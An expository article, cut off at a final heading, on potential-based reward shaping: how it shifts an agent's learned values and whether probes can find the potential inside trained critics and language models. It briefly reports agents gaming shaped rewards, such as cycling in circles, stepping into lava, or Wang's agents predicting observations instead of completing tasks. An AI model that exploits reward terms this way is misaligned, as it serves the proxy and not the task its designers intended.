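# Detecting shaping potentials in a trained agent's internal value representations

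## What is a shaping potential, and how does it change the values an agent learns?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. The reward that defines a task often arrives too rarely to teach the agent much, so designers add extra reward along the way, which is called reward shaping. In the best-understood form of shaping, the extra reward comes from a potential, a function that gives a number to every situation the agent might meet, usually as a rough measure of how promising that situation is. This kind of shaping doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it changes the agent's estimates of future reward by exactly the potential. A trained agent's estimates therefore reflect both the task and the designer's hints about it.

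### States, actions, rewards and values

*Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning gives the standard definitions. A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board. In each state s, the agent chooses an action a, which moves it to a next state s' and brings a reward R(s, a, s'). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

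The agent's task is to maximise its return, the total of its rewards over time. Most versions of the theory give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. A reward of 1 that arrives three steps later therefore counts as γ³. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and matches the intuition that, in OpenAI's words, "cash now is better than cash later".

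Three quantities follow from the return.

- The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy from then on.
- The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a first, whatever the policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards.
- The advantage is the difference between them, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

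Values also obey a consistency rule called the Bellman equation, under which a state's value equals the reward expected on the next step plus γ times the value of the next state.

In current systems, neural networks usually represent these functions. Many algorithms train an actor and a critic together, either as two networks or as one network with two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic estimates V, and the training procedure uses its estimates to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains that judging actions by raw returns gives a very noisy training signal, since each return also reflects the luck of everything before and after the action. A critic removes much of this noise but adds some bias when its estimates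 are wrong. After training, the actor can run without the critic.

### Why designers add reward, and how it goes wrong

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 when it opens a drawer and 0 at all other times. Every failed attempt then gives the learning algorithm the same signal, whether the gripper touched the handle or never came near it. Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that even after a lucky success, the algorithm still has to determine which of many actions led to it.

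Animal trainers faced this problem long before programmers did. A dog that gets a treat only for delivering the slippers may never earn one, so the trainer first rewards it for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Parr's lecture slides, *Shaping* (2024), give this example and another in which the method fails. A soccer robot that gets extra reward for touching the ball can end up vibrating against it without ever trying to score.

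In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, slides for a university seminar, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short track. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every step towards the goal earns an extra 3, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. With no discounting, the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

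The fix is to penalize a step back by as much as the designer rewards a step forward. Klassen assigns the four squares of the track the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, called a potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. These changes cancel over a round trip, so its total reward is −2, the usual penalty for two steps.

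### The shaping term

The general formula comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. For every move from s to s', add the shaping term

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the base reward R, the reward that defines the task. The agent receives only the sum, the shaped reward R' = R + F, as a single number. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal under R' is optimal under R, and the reverse. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions against reading too much into the converse. It concerns guarantees that hold whatever the environment's dynamics, and other forms of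 extra reward can be harmless in environments with the right structure.

Φ doesn't have to describe the task accurately. A good potential can speed up learning and a bad one can slow it down, but neither changes which policy is optimal. Müller and Kudenko rely on this when they show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, ask it which image is closer to the stated goal, and train a potential on its answers. Wrong answers then slow training but don't change what counts as success. *PGPO* (2026) adapts the same differences in potential to divide credit among the steps of long multi-turn tasks.

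### Why the terms cancel

Follow an agent that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The shaping terms, each discounted by its delay, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiply out the brackets. The first contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so those two vanish. The second also contains +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third removes. Every potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. After T steps only the two ends remain:

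γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the term for the last state disappears, as it does under conditions given below, shaping adds a total of −Φ(s₀) to the return, which depends only on where the agent started. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, trace the word "potential" to the same property in physics, where the energy needed to move through certain force fields depends only on the start and end of the path.

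The effect on values is now immediate. Every possible future from s has lost the same amount, Φ(s), so the expected return from s has lost it too:

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Fixing the first action changes nothing, because the agent still starts in s. Hence

Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Subtract one from the other and Φ(s) drops out:

A'(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − Φ(s)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = A(s, a).

Shaping lowers the values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. As Klassen notes, these identities hold for any policy, so shaping also preserves the ranking of suboptimal policies.

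A second route to the same result, close to the one in Klassen's slides, avoids whole journeys and works on a single step. The Bellman equation sets V(s) equal to the expected value of R + γV(s'). Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s') on the right. The left side is now V(s) − Φ(s), and the right side is the expected value of

[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')].

The first bracket is the shaped reward, so V − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped problem and is therefore the shaped value.

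Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can give positive shaping reward, both on single steps and as a whole, although people sometimes say it gives none. Suppose a state s has potential Φ(s) = −1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the agent stays in s forever. Each step gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.01, so the discounted total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 + … = 1. This equals −Φ(s), the total that every other policy receives from the same starting state, so shaping gives staying still no advantage over other policies.

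### When the last term disappears

In a task that never ends, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, meaning that its values stay within fixed limits. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, and so does the product. Many tasks do end, however, when the agent wins, dies or runs out of time. A state where this happens is called a terminal state (unrelated to the "terminal ends" discussed below). In these tasks the leftover term does not shrink away, and it depends on which ending the agent reached.

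Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, uses an example with two exits to show how nonzero potentials at the end of an episode can make an agent prefer the wrong one. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential zero, the shaped reward is 1000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. The agent therefore prefers the first exit whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or roughly 0.1, which covers nearly every discount factor used in practice. Grześ's remedy is to set Φ to zero in whatever state an episode ends, so that the final step cancels any potential the agent has gained or lost.

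This rule is harder to apply when a time limit ends the episode. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) did not set the potential to zero when an episode timed out after 324 steps. With γ at 0.99, the final potential is multiplied by γ^324, or about 0.04, so the policy-invariance guarantee held closely but not exactly.

### A corridor with four squares

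For example, suppose a corridor has squares A, B, C and D in a row, with the goal after D. The agent can step forward or back. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to always step forward. From D, the next step earns the reward, so V(D) = 1. Each step further from the goal multiplies the value by 0.9, so V(C) = 0.9, V(B) = 0.81 and V(A) = 0.729.

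We now add a potential that rises along the corridor (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and is zero at the goal, as Grześ requires. The step from A to B gains a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18. The step into the goal earns the base reward of 1 plus a shaping term of 0 − 0.6, for a total of 0.4.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base value V | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Potential Φ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
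| Shaped reward for stepping forward | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Shaped value V' | 0.729 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The bottom row is the first row minus the second. Computing it from the shaped rewards gives the same values. V'(D) is 0.4, V'(C) is 0.14 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.5, and so on back to A.

Shaping does not change the advantage, as expected. Under the base reward, stepping back from C to B and then walking forward again is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is 0.171 less than V(C). Under the shaped reward, the backward step earns −0.22 and the rest is worth 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.549, for a total of 0.329. This is also 0.171 less than the value of C, which is now 0.5.

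The base values rise towards the goal, but the shaped values in the bottom row fall, so an accurate critic gives its lowest estimate on the square next to the goal. This is correct because value counts only the reward still to come, and by then the agent has already received the shaping reward for approaching the goal. Measured from A, the first three steps add 0.4374 of discounted shaping reward, and the step into the goal subtracts exactly 0.4374. The order reverses because the potential rises by 0.2 per square while the base value rises by about 0.1. A potential that rose more slowly than the base value would not have reversed it. An observer who assumed that the critic's highest estimate marked the agent's goal would place the goal at the wrong end of the corridor.

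In a more extreme case, Φ equals the optimal value function itself (0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1). Every forward step then has a shaped reward of zero, including the last, where a shaping term of −1 cancels the base reward of 1. The step back from C to B has a shaped reward of −0.171, which is its advantage. Ng and colleagues' theorem still applies, so the best policy is still to walk to the goal, but V' is zero on every square and a perfect critic would output zero everywhere. Schulman and colleagues derive the same result for any policy whose own value function serves as the potential. This is ideal for the designer, because a critic that starts at zero has nothing left to learn, but it makes the task harder to infer from the critic.

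### What the theorem leaves open about learning

The theorem applies only to finished policies. A shaped agent and its unshaped twin, an agent trained in the same way on the base reward alone, may still learn at different speeds or make different mistakes during training.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this on a nine-by-nine grid crossed by a strip of lava with one gap. Their agents could see only a patch of the grid around them. One group learned from the base reward alone. A second also received a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, and a third received one based on the shortest walkable path. With a seven-by-seven view, average success over training was 0.56 for the unshaped agents, 0.45 for the straight-line group and 0.84 for the shortest-path group. The difference between the unshaped and straight-line groups was well within chance. The shortest-path group's lead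 over the unshaped agents was borderline at this view size and clearer with a five-by-five view.

In the first 500,000 training steps, lava also ended 53% of episodes for agents shaped with the straight-line potential, against 23% for the unshaped agents. This happened because of the rule that potentials are zero at terminal states. These potentials were negative everywhere else, so an agent that fell into lava went from a negative potential to zero and received a positive shaping reward. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava gave about +0.5, while the best step forward gave about +0.12. Over a full episode, the shaping terms add up to the same total either way, and lava is never the best choice. But an agent that has not yet learned to look more than a step or two ahead can still step into lava for the immediate reward.

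Khabibullaev and Dandekar also describe how shaping affects each half of an actor-critic system. The actor learns from the critic's one-step error, which is the reward plus γ times the next value, minus the present value. Substituting the shaped reward and shaped values into this expression cancels every Φ, so an accurate critic gives the actor the same signal with or without shaping. The equality is exact only if Φ is zero at terminal states, the algorithm handles time limits correctly, and nothing rescales the reward during training, though much standard software does rescale it. The critic has to learn V − Φ, so it is the natural place to start looking for any trace of the potential in a trained system.

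### Looking for the potential, and asking what it would mean

Researchers have two main ways to look. A probe is a small model that they train to predict some quantity from a network's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes an input. An intervention is a deliberate change to those activations, made to see what changes downstream. In the corridor, the critic's output on square B is 0.61. A probe might reveal that the network also carries 0.81 and 0.2 somewhere inside and subtracts one from the other. Or the network may have learned 0.61 directly, with no such parts. (The arithmetic alone cannot say which parts to expect, since 0.61 is the difference of endlessly many pairs of numbers.)

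Even if the probe succeeds, it may not show that the agent wants to reach the goal and treats progress along the corridor as a way of getting there. That conclusion depends on the difference between terminal and instrumental ends. An agent pursues a terminal end for its own sake and an instrumental end as a means to something else, as most people pursue money. The distinction parallels an old one about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value that a thing has "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any other value.

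A number inside a network may not settle whether a shaped agent wants the base reward or the shaping term, partly because philosophers disagree about what wanting is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that the most widely held theory ties desire to dispositions to act, but the base reward and the shaped reward favor the same actions. A rival theory ties desire to whatever drives reward-based learning. In a shaped agent, that was the sum of the base reward and the shaping term, and the agent never received either alone.

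So we can ask whether anyone can find the potential inside a trained network, separate from the base reward, and whether finding it would reveal what the agent ultimately pursues. An answer to one question may not answer the other.

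## What does training on shaped reward leave inside the network?

Different parts of an agent learn from the shaped reward in different ways, so the potential Φ can remain in one part as an exact offset and cancel completely in another. It helps to work out which parts could be expected to contain Φ before training a probe on them. The simplest case is an agent with no neural network, only a table of numbers.

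### A table of action values

In tabular Q-learning, the agent stores one number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s', it changes that entry by a fixed fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in s'. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀. The other receives only the base reward, but its entries start higher by the potential of the state, at Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

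The proof is by induction. Before the first update neither table has changed, so the claim holds. Suppose it has held up to some later step, and write D(s, a) for the total change so far, which is the same in both tables. When both learners now move from s to s', the error of the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The other learner gets no shaping term, but its table already includes the potential, so its error is

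r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for every action in s', so it can be moved outside the maximum as γΦ(s'), and the two errors are equal. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the claim holds at the next step too. In the corridor with four squares, if Q₀ is zero everywhere, a first step from B to C gives both learners an error of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. The shaped learner's error comes from its reward, and the other learner's comes from its starting values.

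The two learners also choose actions in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. Wiewiora notes that almost all commonly used selection rules meet this condition, including rules that always take the highest-valued action and rules that occasionally take a random one instead.

Throughout training, then, each value in the shaped learner's table is exactly Φ(s) lower than the corresponding value in the unshaped learner's table. In states visited often enough for the values to converge, the unshaped table holds the base values Q(s, a) and the shaped table holds Q(s, a) − Φ(s). In unvisited states, the unshaped table still holds its raised starting values, and the shaped table still holds Q₀, with no trace of Φ. A shaped learner's table therefore contains the potential only for states the learner has visited, and there it is combined with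 the value estimate in a single number.

In neural networks the match is only approximate. A network computes all its values from the same weights, so an update for one state also shifts the values of others, which doesn't happen in a table. A network that starts out producing Φ also has different weights from one that starts near zero, so the same error changes the two differently. The match becomes exact again if the designer adds Φ to the network's output by a fixed formula, which has no trainable weights. Wiewiora left the case of continuous states open, and Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of their values.

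### How the potential can reach the actor

All the Φ terms cancel in an accurate critic's one-step errors, so an actor trained with a perfect critic would contain no more information about Φ than an otherwise identical actor trained without shaping. The unshaped actor may still contain some, because distance to the goal, for example, is useful for choosing actions even when it isn't part of the reward.

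Real critics are not perfect, least of all at the start of training, when their outputs are close to zero everywhere. Many actor-critic systems use generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced. It adds up the critic's one-step errors along the agent's path and multiplies each by γλ for every step of delay, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. If the critic's output is exactly zero, the shaping terms contribute

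−Φ(s₀) + (1 − λ)[γΦ(s₁) + γ²λΦ(s₂) + γ³λ²Φ(s₃) + …]

to the estimated advantage of the action taken in s₀. The first term is the same for every action, so it favors none of them. The rest favors actions that lead to states with high potential. At λ = 1 it disappears, which agrees with Schulman and colleagues' result that the estimate is then unbiased however poor the critic is. At λ = 0.95, the setting that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, it amounts to a discounted average of the potential over roughly the next twenty steps.

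This leak shrinks as the critic improves, but it may never disappear. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, the critic has the same limited view as the agent, while Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid. Two positions with different potentials can therefore look identical to the critic, which then has to give both the same estimate.

Information about the potential can also reach the actor through shared layers. If the actor and critic are one network with two outputs, training the critic adjusts the shared layers to help predict V − Φ. A probe on those layers could then find information about Φ that the actor's output never uses.

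Shaping also affects the network in a third way, by changing which states the agent visits early in training, since the actor learns from those states. For example, shaping led some agents to step into lava more often. Some of these effects last. On a version of the grid with walls instead of lava, some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents with a shortest-path potential and a five-by-five view got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

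The effect of shaping on exploration also depends on the agent's initial values. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed this on a 25-by-25 grid in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They used the optimal value function as the potential, which in theory gives the best guidance a potential can give. Agents whose action values all started at zero soon found good routes, but agents whose values started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Müller and Kudenko point out that initial values are hard to set in a deep network. Two shaped agents with the same potential could therefore explore differently and end up with different internal representations.

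### What separate actors and critics encode

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured what the actor and critic networks encode when they share no layers. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. They estimated the mutual information between each network's features and several other quantities, which is the amount of information the features carry about each quantity. The table gives the change relative to a network shared by the actor and critic.

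| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments were consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this specialization with an imaginary assembly line, where the agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor only has to distinguish good parts from bad. The critic has to predict the total future reward, which depends on how many parts are left, and this doesn't require detecting whether the current part is defective. Features that help one network are therefore of little use to the other.

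The 37% rise in the actor is harder to explain, since this actor was not trained to predict value and shared no layers with the critic. The critic could influence it only through the advantage estimates. These estimates had either trained the actor to extract value information or steered the agent towards situations that revealed more of it. Garcin and colleagues measured how much value information the agent's observations contained and what fraction of it the actor extracted. The observations contained more than before, but the fraction did not change significantly, so the rise came from the agent encountering more informative situations.

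They did not study shaping, but the same thing could happen with a potential. A probe might find more information about Φ in a shaped actor than in its twin because shaping led the agent to places where its observations make Φ easier to read.

### Language models trained without a critic

Many language models are trained by reinforcement learning without a critic. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup, in which a state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and an action adds one token, which is a word or a piece of one. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the reward arrives only when the answer is complete.

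A common algorithm for this setting is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and a checker scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

Suppose a designer adds a potential that is zero at the end of every answer, and scores each answer by the sum of its rewards. With γ = 1, the shaping terms along an answer telescope to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the prompt. All answers in the group share the same prompt, so shaping shifts every score and the group average by the same amount, and the spread does not change. For example, if four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.3, the shaped scores are 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each answer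 is still 0.5 above or below it.

The shaped model therefore receives the same updates as its unshaped twin. If both start from the same weights and draw the same random samples, they end with the same weights, apart from rounding errors, and no probe could tell them apart. The cancellation is exact from the first update, whereas in an actor-critic system it depends on an accurate critic. It requires all of the stated conditions, and recent systems violate them in several ways.

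In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) deliberately keep the potential at the end of each attempt. They train models on long computer tasks, where early in training every attempt in a group often fails. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no success, and the model learns nothing from such a group because all the scores are equal. An ordinary potential wouldn't help, since it would lower all eight scores by the same amount. Hu and colleagues instead give each attempt 1 for passing plus 0.25 times its final progress, measured from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that this changes the objective. Progress still has the form of a potential, but the model now earns reward for the progress itself, so training can leave a trace of it in the network.

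A system can also give each token its own credit. If one token leads to a rise of 0.3 in the potential and the next to a fall of 0.3, the total is zero, but training makes the first token more likely and the second less likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward of this kind. They cut each answer into six segments, estimated the chance of success at each cut by sampling continuations, and credited each segment with the change in that chance. After the same number of updates, a small language model trained in this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on new mathematics problems than one that learned from final answers alone. (It was 14.3 points less accurate when both had generated the same amount of text, because the continuations used up most of the budget.)

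Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can turn even a tiny uncancelled shaping reward into a strong training signal. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language-model agents for changes in how well they predicted their next observation. These rewards did not cancel, because the score for the last prediction was not zero, but their total was at most a hundredth of the reward for success. When every attempt in a group failed, almost all the variation in reward came from the prediction rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation scaled them up to the size of a normal training signal. Making them smaller didn't help, because the standard deviation shrank in proportion. Wang tried three sizes across a tenfold range on a set of simulated household tasks, and in every case the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks. When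 Wang removed only the division, the agents did as well as unshaped ones.

### The critic

Of these parts, only the critic has a training target that contains Φ. It learns by reducing the squared difference between its output and an estimate of future reward, in which every reward is the sum R + F. A network can match this target by computing V and Φ separately and subtracting Φ from V, or by learning the difference directly, and the loss does not favor the first method over the second.

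Learning the shaped value directly may also be simpler. For instance, when Φ equals the base value function, the critic only has to output zero, which it can do without representing either function.

In other tasks, separate parts might be easier to learn. Suppose the base value depends on which doors are open and the potential depends only on distance. The critic could then learn one function of the doors and another of the distance, and subtract the second from the first. A probe might find both, but they would be separate because they depend on different features of the task, not because one is a shaping term. If the base value were itself the sum of a function of the doors and a function of the distance, the network might learn those two functions separately for the same reason.

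Some critics may not track value closely enough for the question to arise. Chen and colleagues tested critics on about 5,000 partial solutions to some 1,000 mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of each partial solution by having the language model finish it 20 times and averaging the rewards. They then froze the model and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter PPO critic to predict these values. As a baseline, they used the average reward of the whole group of answers to the problem, regardless of how far the partial solution had got. The critic's average error was 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data, compared with 0.164 for the baseline, and its estimates clustered tightly around the group average.

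Such a critic estimates roughly how hard a problem is but barely tracks whether a particular solution is going well. Chen and colleagues gave rewards only at the end of an answer, so their result does not show what a shaped critic would learn. A potential that changes simply within each answer might be easier to learn than the base value. The critic could then track Φ quite well and V hardly at all, so a probe could find the potential in a critic that has no detailed estimate of the base value.

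### Conditions that could favor separation

The surest way to get separate estimates is to design the network to produce them. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* with SAC-D, a variant of the soft actor-critic algorithm. Its critic has one output, or head, for each component of the reward, and each head learns from its own component alone. In a game about landing a spacecraft, for example, the components include a reward for landing, penalties for crashing and using fuel, and shaping rewards for staying upright and approaching the pad. The sum of the heads gives the overall action value, which the actor uses as usual. The simplest version performed worse than the original algorithm, and closing the gap required two changes to the training procedure.

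If one of the components is a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), an accurate head for it would output −Φ(s), the discounted sum of future shaping terms. MacGlashan and colleagues also measure a component's influence, which is how far the agent's preferred action would move if they removed that component's head. The shaping head would have no influence, however large its output, because −Φ(s) is the same for every action. Some networks for inferring rewards from behavior also have separate reward and shaping heads. In all these systems the designer builds in the separation, so finding it is little evidence of what an ordinary critic would learn.

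An ordinary critic with one output would be more likely to represent the base value and the potential separately if the potential varied across episodes independently of the goal. Suppose each episode uses a goal and a potential drawn at random from ten of each, and the agent can observe both. The critic could learn all 100 combinations separately, or it could learn ten base value functions and ten potentials and subtract the relevant potential from the relevant base value. The second solution requires 20 functions instead of 100, and it would also work for combinations that never came up in training. The base value depends on the agent's policy as well as the goal, but potentials don't change which policy is best. If the agent could not observe or infer which potential was being used, the critic could at best subtract an average of all ten.

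A potential that changes during training might have a similar effect. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential still preserves the best policy, as long as each shaping term evaluates the first state with the potential at the time the agent leaves it and the second state with the potential at the time the agent reaches it. The sum then telescopes as before. Müller and Kudenko rely on this result to keep improving the potential they learn from pairs of images.

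Each revision of the potential changes the critic's target from V minus the old potential to V minus the new one. A network that represented V and the potential separately would have to update only the potential, but an ordinary network can also retrain its output as a whole. Bahrpeyma notes that the theorem does not cover how a neural network handles such a moving target. Once the potential stops changing, keeping the two separate no longer helps the critic.

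The potential can come from the agent's own value estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set each state's potential to η times the agent's current estimate of that state's value, where η is a fixed number, so the potential changes as the estimate does. They show that no fixed potential would produce the same updates, so Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over. In 40 Atari games, with the best η for each, the method improved scores by more than 10% in 21 games and lowered them in 6.

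Although this potential changes throughout training, it is a poor candidate for separation. When learning settles, the shaped value is V' = V − Φ and the potential is Φ = ηV'. Together these give

V' = V / (1 + η) and Φ = ηV / (1 + η).

If η is 0.05, the potential ends up at about 5% of the base value in every state. The best overall setting in the Atari games was about 2, for which the same formulas would give two thirds of the base value, but Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence only for small η. In either case, the final potential is a fixed fraction of the base value, so a probe that predicts one predicts the other equally well.

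## Is there only one way to split a learned value into base reward and potential?

No, the same shaped reward R' can be split into a base reward and a shaping term in infinitely many ways, each with its own "base value" and "potential". The designer knows which split was used to build R', but a researcher who wants to find the potential in a network first has to decide which potential to look for.

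The proof takes a few lines. Choose any function Ψ that gives each state a number, under the same conditions as Φ (zero wherever an episode ends, and bounded if the task never ends). Write F_Φ for the shaping term built from Φ, and F_Ψ for the one built from Ψ. The difference between two shaping terms is itself a shaping term:

F_Φ − F_Ψ = γ[Φ(s') − Ψ(s')] − [Φ(s) − Ψ(s)] = F_(Φ−Ψ).

Now add and subtract F_Ψ in R' = R + F_Φ:

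R' = (R + F_Ψ) + F_(Φ−Ψ).

This has the same form as before, with R + F_Ψ as the base reward and Φ − Ψ as the potential. Shaping R by Ψ lowers its values by Ψ, so the shaped value splits in the same way:

V' = (V − Ψ) − (Φ − Ψ).

Ψ cancels, so V' is the same for every Ψ. By Ng and colleagues' theorem, R + F_Ψ has the same optimal policies as R, so good behaviour does not help us choose between the two rewards.

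There are no other splits. If R' is the sum of a reward R₂ and the shaping term F_Φ₂ of a potential Φ₂, then R₂ = R + F_Φ − F_Φ₂, which is R shaped by Φ − Φ₂. Choosing a split therefore means choosing exactly one number, the value of Φ₂, for each state in which an episode can continue, or four numbers in the corridor with four squares.

### Three descriptions of the same corridor

The table shows the corridor under three choices of Ψ. The designer's split has Ψ = 0. Setting Ψ = Φ leaves no potential. Setting Ψ = V, the optimal value function under the base reward, leaves no base value.

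| | Ψ = 0 | Ψ = Φ | Ψ = V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward for stepping forward from A, B, C, D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Base reward for stepping back from B, C, D | 0, 0, 0 | −0.2, −0.22, −0.24 | −0.154, −0.171, −0.19 |
| Base value of A, B, C, D | 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.729, 0.61, 0.5, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Potential of A, B, C, D | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.729, −0.61, −0.5, −0.4 |
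| Shaped value of A, B, C, D | 0.729, 0.61, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.729, 0.61, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.729, 0.61, 0.5, 0.4 |

Someone who saw only the base rewards would describe three different tasks. Under the designer's split, the task is to reach the goal. With Ψ = Φ, it is to collect a reward for each step forward and avoid a penalty for each step back. With Ψ = V, reaching the goal earns no reward, and the task is to avoid wrong moves. The three splits only group the terms of the same R' differently, so an agent trained on R' was trained on all three tasks at once.

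### What a critic determines, and what behaviour determines

An accurate critic does settle one thing. If we know its action values Q' and how the environment responds to each action, we can rearrange the Bellman equation to get the reward:

R'(s, a) = Q'(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of V' in the next state).

For a step forward from B, this gives the shaped reward, 0.61 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.16. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that action values determine the reward except for how an action's reward varies among the next states it might lead to. But this reward is the sum R', so the choice of Ψ is as free as before.

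An agent's behaviour alone does not determine its reward or its value function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its actions, and much of its theory assumes a "soft-optimal" agent, one that receives a small bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes better actions more often but never rules any action out, so its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that even perfect knowledge of these probabilities does not constrain the value function. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy optimal and has v as its value function.

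They explain this by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in total. That leaves n numbers free, one value of v for each state. If v is zero everywhere, for example, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this log-probability to represent all the rewards that fit. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to actions that have probability zero.

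A critic provides the missing v, so looking inside an agent can solve the classic problem of inverse reinforcement learning. But if the agent was trained with shaping, the recovered reward is the shaped reward rather than the base reward.

### Rules that pick one split

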